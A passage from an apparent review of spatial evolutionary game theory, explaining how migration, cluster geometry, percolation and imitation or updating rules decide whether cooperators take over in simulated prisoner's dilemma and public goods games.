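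Without the drift towards higher payoffs, the left side of the first condition is zero, and the second condition becomes D1·D2 < 0. Neither can hold, so random movement alone never starts a cluster. Combined with the drift, however, it may produce clusters even when the payoffs would otherwise keep players evenly spread, provided cooperators move randomly sufficiently faster than defectors. Helbing suggests that cooperators need both to gather and to reach new places, and that random movement helps with the second.

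The mathematics only shows when an even mixture breaks up. Whether the resulting clusters of cooperators spread or disappear depends on imitation at their borders, and Helbing left the conditions for that to later work.

### Random moves at the border of a cluster

Random movement can help a cluster that already exists. Yang, Wang and Wang (2010), in *Universal role of migration in the evolution of cooperation*, let 1,024 players wander regardless of payoff on a plane, a square grid and three kinds of network. The players copied their best neighbour, and several could occupy the same place. With P = S = 0, a little wandering raised the share of cooperators above its level without movement over a wide range of T. On the networks, this meant moving to a neighbouring site once in a thousand rounds. When players moved every round, defectors took over everywhere. On square grids and random networks,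 cooperation also fell below its level without movement when T was large.

To explain the gain, Yang and colleagues placed five cooperators in a cross on a grid full of defectors, with four neighbours per site and T = 1.4. The centre earns 4 and each arm earns 1. A defector at the tip of an arm earns 1.4, more than the cooperator it touches, so it keeps defecting, and the cross neither grows nor shrinks.

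If the cooperator on one arm then moves into the centre, two cooperators share that site. The three cooperators still on arms now each have two cooperating neighbours and earn 2. A defector that touches only one arm still earns 1.4, so it switches to cooperating. One round later the two defectors between arms also switch, bringing the number of cooperators from five to twelve. Growth then stops until someone moves again.

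Yang and colleagues found the same effect on a plane. They started with cooperators in a central square surrounded by defectors, at T = 1.5. When players moved slowly, the cooperators eventually dominated the whole population, but when nobody moved, the square hardly changed.

This mechanism works only if players can crowd together. In Helbing and Yu's model a site can hold only one player, so a cooperator that steps back from the border cannot add to its neighbours' payoffs in this way. In both models, though, a border that would otherwise be stuck can start to advance when a player moves.

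### What if information and space are less generous?

Helbing and Yu's players test dozens of sites before each move, without reducing their payoff. They know exactly what they would earn at each site, although another player may move or change strategy before they earn it. Wu, Fu and Wang (2011) considered this a rather strong requirement in *Moving Away from Nasty Encounters Enhances Cooperation in Ecological Prisoner's Dilemma Game*.

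The number of sites a player tests matters little. Buesser, Tomassini and Antonioni (2013), in *Opportunistic Migration in Spatial Evolutionary Games*, simulated 1,000 players with eight neighbouring sites each, who tested either 20 randomly chosen positions or one. Averaged over prisoner's dilemmas with T up to 2 and S down to −1, the share of cooperators was between 0.30 and 0.33 with 20 tests, depending on how far players could move, and between 0.33 and 0.41 with one test. Testing more than about four sites did not make the population settle faster.

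Even with a single test, players learn a site's payoff before moving there. Yu and Helbing replaced the test with the residents' accumulated wealth, which people can observe more easily, and let players move to the richest neighbourhood within reach. Cooperative clusters formed in this version too.

Wu and colleagues removed advance knowledge altogether. In their model, pairs of neighbours play one game at a time on a half-empty grid. A cooperator that meets a defector moves to a random empty site nearby, and when two defectors meet, one of them moves. After a number of games, all players update their strategies by probabilistic imitation. Cooperators took over the whole grid if there were enough games between updates, because they had time to gather before defectors could convert them. If there were only a few games between updates, the clusters stayed small and died out.

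The results of Wu and colleagues suggest that leaving bad neighbourhoods at random can be enough to promote cooperation when players move much more often than they imitate. This challenges Helbing's argument in the pattern-formation paper that leaving at random would not promote cooperation effectively, and that players must also seek out good neighbourhoods.

Yu and Helbing included a moving cost proportional to distance in their equations, then neglected it on the grounds that it would be small compared with the gains. Helbing expected costly movement to produce similar results, since cooperators who flee and defectors who follow would both have to pay. Bara, Santos and Turrini (2024) tested moving costs in a game about pollution in *The impact of mobility costs on cooperation and welfare*. Cooperators pay to clean their surroundings, defectors pollute theirs, and everyone can pay to move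 somewhere cleaner. On sparsely populated grids, cooperation was lowest when moving cost a little, and high costs could promote it. This result may not carry over to Helbing and Yu's grid, because pollution reaches beyond the nearest neighbours, but it shows that small moving costs can't always be neglected.

Empty sites give players somewhere to go and reduce the number of defectors around a cluster. Buesser and colleagues compared grids with players on 20, 50 and 80 percent of the sites, and found that cooperation fell steadily as the grid filled up, mainly in the prisoner's dilemma and where S was low. The grid therefore doesn't have to be exactly half empty, but crowding makes cooperation harder. This also seems to be true when simulated players learn by trial and error instead of copying others. In one version of the model in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma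 with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), cooperation was lowest when the grid was almost full.

Neighbourhoods also have to be small. Helbing and Yu reported that playing with eight neighbours instead of four widened the range of payoffs that favour cooperation. Buesser and colleagues confirmed that cooperation can gain with eight neighbours, but in the prisoner's dilemma the gains shrank with 28 and disappeared with 80.

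Their example is a 3×3 block of cooperators on a full grid, with P = 0. With eight neighbours, the centre of the block earns 8R and the highest-earning defector outside earns 3T. With 28 neighbours, that defector plays seven of the nine cooperators and earns 7T, while the centre also plays 20 defectors and earns 8R + 20S. If R = 1, the defector earns more whenever T is above 8/7, even if S is zero. At T = 1.3, for example, it earns 9.1 and the centre earns 8.

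The copying rule may be the most serious restriction on Helbing and Yu's result. They said that their conclusions held for other update rules, but Buesser and colleagues got a different result when they replaced best-neighbour imitation with the Fermi rule. With K at 1 or below, where copying depends strongly on payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma ended in full defection even though players could still move to better sites.

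Cooperators on a fixed network cannot move away from a defector or regroup elsewhere, as they can with success-driven migration. Helbing and Yu never saw an outbreak of cooperation when players could only imitate under the same random changes. Their result is therefore weak evidence that cooperators can take over the fixed networks that Kleineberg and Helbing studied in 2017, which have to be judged on their own simulations.

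### Players who learn only from their own experience

Helbing later dropped imitation too. In *Emergence of social cohesion in a model society of greedy, mobile individuals*, Roca and Helbing (2011) simulated players who know only their own earnings. They keep doing what satisfies them and otherwise change their behaviour or location.

The players have up to eight neighbours and play a public goods game, in which each member of a group may contribute one unit, a fixed factor multiplies the total, and everyone in the group gets an equal share. Each player takes part in the group around itself and in the groups around each of its neighbours. Xia, Meloni and Moreno (2012), in *Effects of Environment Knowledge on Agglomeration and Cooperation*, set out the rules in full. A player's aspiration lies between the lowest and the highest payoff it remembers:

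aspiration = α · highest + (1 − α) · lowest

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the player's greediness. If the latest payoff falls short of the aspiration, the player switches strategy with probability tanh(shortfall/8) and, with a separate chance of the same size, moves to a random empty site within a certain range. For example, a player with a greediness of 0.3 whose remembered payoffs range from 0 to 20 aspires to 6. If it earns 4, the shortfall is 2, so it has a 24 percent chance of switching and a separate 24 percent chance of moving. Satisfaction also varies slightly at random, so even in a population of defectors, players occasionally try cooperation.

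Xia and colleagues repeated the simulation with 5,000 players, who all started as defectors, on a half-empty 100×100 grid. With greediness at 0.3 and contributions multiplied by 5, cooperators grew to about 70 percent of the population, and players gathered more closely than before.

The dilemma in this game is milder than it looks, because contributors lose only in groups of six or more. A player who contributes one unit gets back 5 divided by the size of the group, which is 1.25 in a group of four. On a half-empty grid with players placed at random, the average group has about five members. Cooperation can therefore begin in small groups, where contributors lose nothing, but it becomes harder to sustain as successful groups grow.

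Roca and Helbing found that a gradual rise in greediness increases players' returns at first but eventually destroys both cooperation and the groups. Helbing's explanation, in the Santa Fe Institute's *freeloaders will contribute eventually*, is that people who have been doing better come to expect further gains, and these expectations can destroy the cooperation that produced them.

Comparing oneself with others can have a similar effect. When Xia and colleagues made players' satisfaction depend on doing better than their average neighbour, cooperation dropped substantially. But cooperation increased when players who had just moved copied the most successful person in their new neighbourhood.

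Roca told Dambrot (2011), in *Cooperation vs. Competition*, that cooperation is hard to explain if people are strong optimisers or imitators, and much easier to explain if they only want to be reasonably satisfied. He said that more experiments were needed to show which of these models describes people better, and that his group had just run one in Zurich.

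## When do separate clusters merge, and what keeps them apart?

In Helbing and Yu's best-known simulation, one cluster formed by chance and grew among scattered defectors. In most simulations of imitation, however, the players stay where they are, a random subset of them start as cooperators, and many clusters grow at the same time. Whether cooperation then takes over depends on how many clusters survive the first few rounds and on what happens when they meet.

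### Cooperation falls before it rises

Shigaki, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of Initial Fraction of Cooperators on Cooperative Behavior*, simulated 10,000 players on a full square grid with four neighbours each. All players updated at once by best-neighbour imitation. The payoffs were R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + r and S = −r, so r sets how hard the dilemma is. Most of the analysis used r = 0.2. They varied the initial share of cooperators and ran each setting up to 100 times.

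When half the players cooperate at first, a run usually has two phases. In the "enduring" period, the share of cooperators drops steeply. An average cooperator has two cooperating and two defecting neighbours and earns 1.6, while an average defector earns 2.4, so most cooperators have a defecting neighbour who earns more than they do. Any cooperators who remain are in compact clusters. These clusters then grow in the "expanding" period, because by then most defectors have only defecting neighbours and earn nothing.

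On this grid, the final share of cooperators was highest when only about 15 percent of players cooperated at first. Most runs that started with fewer cooperators ended with none. Cooperators always survived when the initial share was higher, but more defectors survived too. In the snapshots that Shigaki and colleagues show for a 15 percent start, a few clusters survive the first phase and then spread over almost the whole grid. Many clusters survive when the run starts at 85 percent, and defectors remain between them.

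Starting with fewer cooperators helped only when r was below about 0.3. This is close to r = 1/3, above which a block of cooperators can no longer grow at its corners (growth there requires 1 + r < 2 − 2r). On scale-free networks, however, where a few hubs have very many neighbours, starting with more cooperators usually helped.

### How likely is a random start to contain a seed cluster?

The failures below 15 percent have a simple explanation, which is that a random start with few cooperators may not contain a cluster that can grow. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman (2011), in *The topological issues of cooperation*, estimated the probability. They considered payoffs at which a 2×2 block of cooperators can grow. If each player cooperates with probability p, the four players of a given square all cooperate with probability p⁴. A grid of N sites contains N such squares, so if one treats the squares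 as independent, the probability that at least one of them is a seed is

P = 1 − (1 − p⁴)^N

A 2×2 block also grows at the payoffs Shigaki and colleagues used, so the formula applies to their grid of 10,000 sites. The probability that the grid starts with at least one such block is 6 percent for p = 0.05, 63 percent for p = 0.10 and 99 percent for p = 0.15. It rises steeply just below the share at which their populations did best. The probability also increases with the size of the grid. A grid of a million sites that starts with 5 percent cooperators contains about six such blocks on average, so a low share that usually fails on a small grid may succeed on a large one.

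In the simulations by Kuperman and Risau-Gusman, cooperation took over less often than the formula predicts, because stray cooperators can destroy a 2×2 block just as they can a 3×3 one. Two strays are enough if they are next to defectors on opposite sides of the block. On the four-neighbour grid, there are twelve sites around a 2×2 block where a cooperator would raise the payoff of a defector bordering the block. When 15 percent of sites start as cooperators, the chance that all twelve hold defectors is only 14 percent.

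On a random network, clusters can instead help each other grow. Three connected cooperators can be enough to start a star, which normally stops growing once it is complete. If outer members of two stars are linked to each other, both have two cooperating neighbours and can convert their other neighbours, so both clusters grow. Larger clusters are more likely to have such links. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman estimate that a cluster on a network of 10,000 players with eight neighbours each is likely to keep growing once it has around a hundred members.

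This fits the finding that when only 10 percent of players cooperated at first, cooperators survived in more runs on random networks than on grids. When half the players cooperated at first, finding a seed was no longer a problem, and the final share of cooperators was higher on the grid.

### Why many clusters can do worse than a few

A seed is almost certain to exist in a population that starts with 85 percent cooperators, so something else must hold cooperation back there. Shigaki and colleagues followed the number of clusters, their average size and their shape. The shape measure compares links inside a cluster with links to the defectors around it. Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, define it as

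g = (2I − O) / (2I + O)

where I is the number of links between members of the cluster and O the number of links from members to defectors. A lone cooperator scores −1. With four neighbours per site, a 2×2 block has I = 4 and O = 8, so it scores 0, and a 10×10 block scores 0.8.

From a 15 percent start, clusters became fewer, larger and more compact throughout the run. From an 85 percent start, they first became more numerous, smaller and more ragged, as defectors broke up large connected areas. This trend reversed only in the expanding period. Shigaki and colleagues conclude that the many surviving clusters hindered each other.

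The payoffs suggest how defectors can keep clusters apart. With T = 1.2 and S = −0.2, a defector that touches three cooperators earns 3.6, while a cooperator beside it earns at most 2.8, so the defector never switches. A cluster expanding through solid defector territory mostly meets defectors that touch only one or two cooperators, but more defectors end up touching three where ragged clusters close in from several sides.

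Lone defectors are the other problem. When 85 percent of the network starts as cooperators, the probability that all four neighbours of a defector cooperate is 0.85⁴, or 52 percent, so about 780 of the 1,500 defectors are alone among cooperators. As with Helbing and Yu's payoffs, each lone defector converts its four neighbours, and the resulting cross of five defectors lasts indefinitely if no other defectors are nearby. When only 15 percent start as cooperators, about four of the 8,500 defectors have four cooperating neighbours.

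Kitts and colleagues found a similar effect on a grid with eight neighbours. In their simulations, with 1,000 runs per setting, the highest level of cooperation was almost 10 percent higher when 30 percent of players cooperated at first than when 50 percent did. They offer the same explanation, that once clusters form easily, additional cooperators mainly isolate the defectors, which then have only cooperating neighbours to exploit. Starting with 10 percent was worse still. Where the dilemma was mild, the average from that start was moderate, but cooperation spread widely in only a few runs and died out in many.

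### When does one cluster span the grid?

Even when cooperators are common, they may not be connected to one another. Percolation theory studies when such connections form. Suppose each square of an endless chessboard is coloured black with probability p, independently of the others, and black squares that share a side are joined. When p is small, the black squares form small islands, which grow and merge as p rises. At a critical value of p, about 0.593 for the square grid, an island appears that stretches across the whole board. *Spatial patterns and scale freedom in a Prisoner's Dilemma cellular automata* uses this value as its reference point.

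Researchers can find the threshold by measuring the fraction of all sites that belong to the largest cluster on larger and larger grids. As the grids grow, this fraction shrinks towards zero below the threshold and settles at a positive value above it.

Imitation makes neighbours alike, so players' strategies aren't independent, and this can shift the threshold for a cluster to span the grid. In *Spatial patterns and scale freedom in a Prisoner's Dilemma cellular automata*, for example, clusters of defectors often spanned the grid even though only about half the players defected.

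*Cooperation percolation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (Yang, Rong and Wang, 2014) examines how many players must cooperate at the start for a spanning cluster to exist at the end. Each player had four neighbours, with R = 1 and S = P = 0. Players took turns in random order, and each copied the highest earner among itself and its neighbours. The grids had up to 1600×1600 sites, with 1,000 runs at that size and up to 20,000 on smaller grids.

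| Temptation T | Starting share of cooperators needed for a spanning cluster |
|---|---|
| Between 1 and 4/3 | 0.755 |
| Between 4/3 and 3/2 | No share short of 1 |
| Between 3/2 and 2 | 0.955 |
| Above 2 | No share short of 1 |

Oddly, a spanning cluster can form when T is between 3/2 and 2 but not when T is slightly below 3/2. Following a single defector in a population of cooperators shows why.

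The defector earns 4T, which is more than 4, so the first of its neighbours to take a turn copies it. The two defectors then touch three cooperators each and earn 3T, which is less than 4 if T is below 4/3. Every cooperator beside them has another neighbour that earns 4, so defection spreads no further.

If T is between 3/2 and 2, the defectors at the two ends of the pair earn 3T, which is more than 4, so they convert further neighbours and a chain grows. A defector in the middle of the chain touches two cooperators and earns 2T, which is between 3 and 4. It doesn't copy the cooperators beside it, because they earn 3, and they don't copy it, because the cooperators behind them earn 4. The chain stops growing when its ends turn back alongside it, because a defector there touches only two cooperators.

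If T is between 4/3 and 3/2, the ends of the chain still grow, but defectors in the middle earn 2T, which is less than the 3 earned by the cooperators beside them. The middle defectors go back to cooperating, which breaks the chain. Each break creates new ends, which earn 3T and start converting cooperators again. In a simulation by Yang, Rong and Wang, a single defector on a 99×99 grid eventually produced a net of defectors that cut the cooperators into many small clusters.

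Above T = 2, a single defector is enough to eliminate cooperation altogether.

At the two thresholds below 1, clusters merge in ways that physicists know from other systems. For T below 4/3, the largest cluster at the threshold occupies a share of the grid proportional to N^(−0.051), where N is the number of sites, so its share is about a fifth smaller on a grid with a hundred times as many sites. The exponent for independently coloured squares is −0.052. For T between 3/2 and 2, the exponent is −0.082, close to the −0.084 of "invasion percolation with trapping", a model of one fluid pushing another out of porous rock and leaving pockets of it behind.

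### Why 15 percent was best in one model and too few in the other

Shigaki and colleagues found that cooperation did best when 15 percent of the population started as cooperators, whereas Yang, Rong and Wang found that a spanning cluster required a start of at least 75.5 percent. Part of the difference lies in what they measured. Shigaki and colleagues counted all cooperators, so scattered defectors lowered the score. Yang, Rong and Wang measured the largest cluster, which can span the grid even if it is full of small holes. A start with 85 percent cooperators can therefore produce a spanning cluster and still score poorly on overall cooperation.

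The share of all cooperators also behaved differently. It rose towards 1 as the starting share increased in the simulations by Yang, Rong and Wang. The timing of updates probably explains much of this. Suppose cooperators form a straight border on the four-neighbour grid at T = 1.2. If everyone updates at once, the whole row of defectors in front of the border switches together. If players take turns, some defectors in the row switch before others. A defector whose neighbours on both sides have already switched touches three cooperators and earns 3.6, while no cooperator beside it earns more than 3. It keeps defecting, and the border can move past it. A cluster that grows from a small seed therefore leaves defectors behind it when players take turns, but not when everyone updates at once.

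The payoffs also differ, though less. At r = 0.2 the game of Shigaki and colleagues would fall into the lowest of the four ranges of T, except that S is −0.2 instead of 0. A cooperator at the corner of a cluster therefore earns 1.6 instead of 2, so ragged borders reduce cooperators' payoffs more.

Both results are specific to their models, so neither is a general law about how many cooperators a population needs. The best starting share of 15 percent comes from a grid of a particular size and a rule that lets borders advance in step. The threshold of 75.5 percent applies to a model in which cooperators start in random places and nobody makes mistakes. Yang, Rong and Wang left open whether the threshold would exist under the Fermi rule.

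### Strips of defectors between clusters

With eight neighbours, even simultaneous updating leaves defectors between clusters. Segovia-Martin ran 1,000 simulations for each of 24 values of T between 1 and 2, on a 100×100 grid and on a random network of 10,000 players with eight neighbours each. Half the players started as cooperators, S and P were 0, and everyone updated at once by best-neighbour imitation. After 100 rounds, a program sorted every remaining cluster by shape.

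On the grid, cooperation did not spread to every player even at T = 1, where defecting against a cooperator gives no higher payoff than cooperating with one. About 94.5 percent of players cooperated at the end, and the rest formed thin strips of defectors that never disappeared.

The edge calculation for eight neighbours shows why such strips last. Suppose two clusters with straight borders approach each other at T below 5/3. Each border advances one row per round, so the gap shrinks by two rows. If the gap is an even number of rows wide, it shrinks to two rows, which both switch in the same round, and the clusters merge. If the gap is odd, a single row of defectors remains. Each of these defectors touches three cooperators on each side and earns 6T, while the cooperators beside it earn 5, so it does not switch. Whether two straight borders merge can therefore depend on whether the gap between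 them was odd or even.

Defectors in the strip earn 6T. When T is below 4/3, this is less than the 8 that cooperators further inside the clusters earn, so the cooperators at the border keep cooperating and the strip stays one row wide. When T is above 4/3, the border cooperators copy the defectors and the strip widens to three rows. Defectors in the outer rows then touch only three cooperators and earn 3T, less than the 5 that the cooperators next to them earn, so they switch back, and the strip alternates between one row and three. This agrees with the simulations, in which the strips thickened as T rose and almost no cluster kept the same members from one round to the next.

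Strips seem to have kept few clusters apart, although Segovia-Martin writes that they prevent merging. Up to T = 1.55, runs on the grid ended with about one cluster on average, except at T = 1.40, where the average was 3.5. Most strips must therefore have been holes and cracks within a single connected cluster. They kept cooperation below 100 percent, but clusters merged around them.

Strips of defectors can also enter a cluster from outside. Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation in regular lattices*, placed one cluster among defectors on a grid with eight neighbours. They used a public goods game with groups of nine, in which each player earned only from the group centred on itself. Players copied by the Fermi rule with K = 0.001. When the multiplier on contributions was slightly below the group size, the cluster expanded but lines of defectors kept growing into it, and both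 strategies survived. When the multiplier was slightly above the group size, the defectors died out. But then a contributor gets back more than it puts in even if nobody else contributes, so there is no dilemma.

Empty sites between players can help cooperators. *Percolation on complex networks* (2021), a review, reports that in public goods games where only some sites hold players, cooperation does best at the percolation threshold, the density at which the players only just form one connected network. The review cites Peng and Li, who argue that the thin, irregular connections at this density act as a barrier that defection can hardly ever cross, while cooperation sometimes does.

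### The collapse near T = 5/3

The table gives Segovia-Martin's average results after 100 rounds. The number of clusters includes lone cooperators.

| T | Grid: cooperators | Grid: clusters per run | Random network: cooperators | Random network: clusters per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 94.5% | 1.0 | 91.4% | 1.0 |
| 1.15 | 88.2% | 1.0 | 63.5% | 1.5 |
| 1.40 | 82.4% | 3.5 | 21.1% | 147 |
| 1.55 | 88.3% | 1.0 | 0.3% | 2.7 |
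| 1.60 | 43.0% | 61 | 0.2% | 1.0 |
| 1.65 | 20.9% | 65 | 0.3% | 2.0 |
| 1.70 | 0.02% | 0.23 | 0.4% | 2.1 |
| 2.00 | 0.0008% | 0.008 | 0.03% | 0.29 |

On the grid, cooperation collapses in two stages. The first comes at T = 1.60, although a 3×3 block can still grow there. Segovia-Martin attributes the drop to large, irregular or chain-like clusters, which account for most of the growth at lower T but become unstable or stop expanding at about this point. The average run then ends with about sixty clusters that keep changing, instead of one that covers most of the grid.

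The value 1.60 is also the point above which cooperators lose ground at corners and dents in a border. Segovia-Martin describes the decline as a slowing of growth and measures the speed of the border by 5 − 3T. Under best-neighbour imitation, though, 5 − 3T is the margin by which border cooperators win, and a straight border moves one row per round as long as that margin is positive. The decline comes from the places where the border isn't straight.

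The results for T between 1.60 and 5/3 may also depend on how long the runs lasted. At T = 1.65 the average share was 21 percent with a standard deviation of 14, while Nowak gives about 30 percent for the same range. In some runs the surviving clusters had probably not yet spread across the grid after 100 rounds.

The second stage comes at T = 5/3, where straight borders stop moving. From this value up, cooperators can survive only in rectangles that are complete within the first few rounds, because clusters cannot grow later. Every cluster that lasted above this value was a solid rectangle of at least 3×3. At T = 1.70, the 1,000 runs produced about 226 of these rectangles in total, and roughly three quarters were 3×3. At T = 2 there were eight, six of them 3×3 and two 3×4.

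These numbers are low even for a random start. On average, about 20 of the 10,000 players start as cooperators with eight cooperating neighbours, so there are usually many 3×3 blocks at the beginning. Yet on average, fewer than one run in four left a block at T = 1.70. The many stray cooperators in the first rounds raise the payoffs of nearby defectors enough to destroy most blocks before the strays around them disappear.

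Cooperation on the random network fell at a much lower T. It dropped from about 92 percent at T = 1.10 to 64 percent at 1.15 and 19 percent at 1.45. At T = 1.45, the average run ended with 181 clusters, mostly lone cooperators. Stray cooperators kept many incomplete stars from recruiting their missing members. Above T = 1.5, little remained except complete stars and joined pairs of stars, which made up about nine in ten of the surviving clusters at T = 1.80.

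Above 5/3, the random network nevertheless kept more cooperators than the grid because complete stars turned up more often than isolated rectangles. All the runs used the same random network, so they don't show how much the numbers would vary between networks.

On both kinds of network, the most common survivor at high T contained a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperated. Segovia-Martin suggests that this may hold for any network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, under the same rule and payoffs, but has tested it only with eight neighbours each.

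### How a single cluster fares, by size

With best-neighbour imitation, a cluster of a given shape surrounded only by defectors on a grid always has the same fate. When copying involves chance, identical clusters can have different fates, and their size affects the odds. Fu and colleagues placed one square cluster of 3×3, 5×5 or 15×15 cooperators in the middle of a 125×125 grid of defectors with eight neighbours per site, and ran each setting 1,000 times.

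Players took turns in random order. Each looked at a random neighbour and, if that neighbour earned more, copied it with a probability proportional to the difference. The payoffs were R = 1, S = 0, T = 1 + u and P = u, where u is the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit it gives. A cluster counted as successful if its descendants reached the edge of the grid.

When u was small, clusters of all three sizes succeeded. As u rose, small clusters failed more often, while large ones still succeeded almost every time until u approached 0.15. Above that value, clusters of every size failed. The edge condition for best-neighbour imitation would let a straight border advance up to u = 0.25, so clusters need a milder dilemma to spread when players copy by chance.

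The size of the initial cluster affected cooperators' survival only in the prisoner's dilemma. In the snowdrift game, even a lone cooperator could start a successful invasion.

Successful clusters grew in two stages, as *Spatial Invasion of Cooperation* (Langer, Nowak and Hauert, 2008) had also found. First the cooperators and nearby defectors quickly reached a local balance, while the total number of cooperators hardly rose. Then the mixed area spread outwards in two dimensions at a steady pace, so the number of cooperators grew with the square of time until the area reached the edge of the grid. The balance behind the advancing border stayed about the same, so the local mixture gives a good estimate of the final share of cooperators.

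When u was below 0.06, Fu and colleagues saw cooperators grow into a single connected cluster with strands of defectors running through it. Above 0.06, defectors split it into separate compact clusters, and above about 0.1, cooperators were no longer the majority. Near the extinction threshold, the average cluster had about 60 members, which they interpret as the minimum size that cooperators need to survive. Because this is an average over clusters that were constantly splitting and changing, a slightly smaller cluster won't necessarily die out.

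Flores and colleagues varied the size of the cluster one player at a time on the four-neighbour square grid and the kagome lattice. The kagome lattice is a pattern of triangles and hexagons in which each player also has four neighbours, but any two linked players share one neighbour. In this public goods game, players earned from the groups centred on themselves and on each of their neighbours. Each group had five players, and its contributions were multiplied by 4. Players again copied by the Fermi rule with K = 0.001. In 1,000 runs for each size, clusters of up to three cooperators always died out. Clusters of four to six survived more often on the kagome lattice, and clusters of seven to thirteen survived more often on the square grid.

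Adding members to a cluster stopped helping once it had about five cooperators on the kagome lattice or nine on the square grid. At that size, it filled all the sites that shared the most groups with its centre. A larger cluster was what a smaller one would have become a few rounds later.

Whenever the cooperators survived, they ended up as about 54 percent of the population on the square grid and 22 percent on the kagome lattice. These are essentially the shares that Flores and colleagues found when half the players cooperated at first. The size of the initial cluster affected whether cooperators survived, but not their final share.

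## Does the takeover depend on how players imitate?

On a four-neighbour grid with R = 1, S = P = 0 and T = 1.2, a cluster of cooperators ends up spanning the grid if players take turns copying their best neighbour and 80 percent of them cooperate at first. If they use the Fermi rule with K = 0.4, cooperators die out. The grid and the payoffs are the same in both cases, so the difference has to come from how players copy. Lowering T to 1.05 lets cooperators survive under the Fermi rule, but only alongside defectors.

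### Copying the best neighbour or a random one

Roca and colleagues compared copying rules across 1,681 games. They fixed R = 1 and P = 0 and varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1, which covers the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. Each run started with 10,000 players, half of them cooperators. One of the rules was payoff-proportional copying, in which a player compares payoffs with one random neighbour. This rule leads to the replicator equation when everyone meets everyone.

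In the prisoner's dilemma, only best-neighbour imitation clearly helped cooperators. Under payoff-proportional copying, defection won almost everywhere, just as it does when every player meets every other player. Grids helped cooperators under every imitation rule only in the stag hunt.

The two imitation rules give different results at a straight border on an eight-neighbour grid. With T = 1.2 and S = −0.3, an edge cooperator earns 4.1 and the defector facing it earns 3.6. If everyone copies the best neighbour at once, the whole row of defectors switches to cooperation together. Under payoff-proportional copying, each has only a 1.6 percent chance of switching per round, so they switch one by one. The first to switch has five defecting neighbours and earns 1.5, while the defectors on either side of it now touch four cooperators and earn 4.8. Its chance of switching back is 6.9 percent per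 round, more than four times its original chance of switching.

Hauert concluded that grids help cooperators in part of the prisoner's dilemma almost regardless of the imitation rule. Roca and colleagues reply that Hauert's runs lasted only 48 rounds, while on a grid of that size probabilistic rules need well over 1,000 rounds to settle. Their criticism doesn't affect Hauert's growth conditions for best-neighbour imitation, which come from comparing payoffs.

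The copying rule also explains a contradiction about the snowdrift game. Killingback and Doebeli, using best-neighbour imitation, reported in 1996 that a grid helps cooperators, while Hauert and Doebeli, using payoff-proportional copying, reported in 2004 that it often hurts them.

### Why triangles between neighbours help

Best-neighbour imitation helps cooperators much more on some networks than on others. In simulations by Roca and colleagues, a four-neighbour grid supported cooperation about as well as a random network where everyone had four neighbours. With six or eight neighbours per player, the grid supported it far better.

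They attribute this to triangles, meaning sets of three players all linked to one another. On a four-neighbour grid, no two neighbours of a player are linked to each other, while on an eight-neighbour grid 3/7 of the pairs are. A defector that copies a cooperator on the eight-neighbour grid is usually already linked to some of that cooperator's cooperating neighbours, so it has several cooperating partners as soon as it switches. The border of a cooperating cluster can cross the whole population this way only if the triangles connect throughout the network.

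Randomly rerouting 1 percent of the links barely changed the final outcome, since most triangles remained. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether triangles matter. Roca and colleagues point out that those who saw no effect had used a four-neighbour grid, which has no triangles.

### Occasional mistakes can free a stuck border

Roca and colleagues later mixed the two rules. At each update, a player used payoff-proportional copying with probability ρ and best-neighbour imitation otherwise. On an eight-neighbour grid with T = 1.1 and S = −0.7, either rule alone led to full defection, but the mixture led to almost full cooperation over a wide range of ρ.

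At these payoffs a straight edge is frozen, although a single cooperator sticking out from it would be enough to fill the next row. Best-neighbour imitation never produces that cooperator, but the mixture can, in three steps:

1. An edge cooperator uses payoff-proportional copying and copies a defector facing it, which leaves a dent in the edge.
2. The defectors facing the dent now touch only two cooperators and earn 2.2. Before the dent closes, one of them copies an edge cooperator that earns 2.9, and now sticks out from the edge.
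3. The defectors beside it follow best-neighbour imitation and switch one after another.

The first two steps both depend on payoff-proportional copying, so they happen at a rate proportional to ρ². When ρ is close to zero, the wait becomes extremely long.

The mixture replaces the usual edge condition with the condition for filling a row, 6 + 2S > 4T. At S = −0.7 this raises the limit on T from 0.97 to 1.15, so cooperators can win at T = 1.1. Above T = 4/3, however, rough borders help defectors invade, because a defector that touches six cooperators earns more than the 8 earned by a cooperator deep inside the cluster. The mixture therefore extends cooperation mainly to games where a player gains little by exploiting a cooperator but loses a lot by cooperating with a defector.

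The effect doesn't require payoff-proportional copying. It also occurred when players copied a random neighbour regardless of payoff, as long as they did so rarely. So although cooperators depend heavily on best-neighbour imitation in the prisoner's dilemma, players don't have to use it every time.

### Updating together or one at a time

Nowak and May had all players copy at the same moment. In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, Huberman and Glance (1993) objected that real populations rarely update in unison. They repeated one of Nowak and May's simulations, which starts with a single defector in the middle of a 99×99 grid of cooperators. When everyone updated together, defectors and cooperators formed a large symmetrical pattern that was still there after 217 rounds. When players updated one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred rounds.

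Nowak and May saw such patterns when T was between 1.8 and 2 and each player also played against itself. At T = 1.9, an edge cooperator earns 6, including 1 from itself, and the defector facing it earns 5.7. If everyone updates together, the whole row of defectors switches and the border advances.

If one defector switches before the others, the defectors on either side of it touch four cooperators and earn 7.6, while the best cooperators they touch earn 7. They therefore keep defecting, and the new cooperator copies them and goes back to defecting on its next turn. Cooperators can no longer advance along a straight border, but defectors can still invade, because a defector that touches five cooperators earns 9.5 and no cooperator can earn more than 9.

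Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that grids help cooperators in a wide variety of settings. Roca and colleagues later repeated all their simulations with players updating one at a time. Payoff-proportional copying gave nearly the same results either way. Under best-neighbour imitation, the only important differences were in snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3, which include Huberman and Glance's game.

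Huberman and Glance were therefore right about the game they chose, but their result doesn't carry over to most other games. However, Roca and colleagues measured the overall share of cooperators, which a few leftover defectors barely change. Those defectors matter more for a takeover, and on the four-neighbour grid a border leaves some behind when players take turns.

Updating can also be partly simultaneous. *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* (2014) reports that Grilo and Correia varied the share of players who update in the same round and found that gradual changes in this share can change the level of cooperation abruptly. Huberman and Glance themselves found that cooperators did better when players took turns but reacted to out-of-date scores, and that longer delays led to more cooperation.

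### Where simultaneous copying never settles

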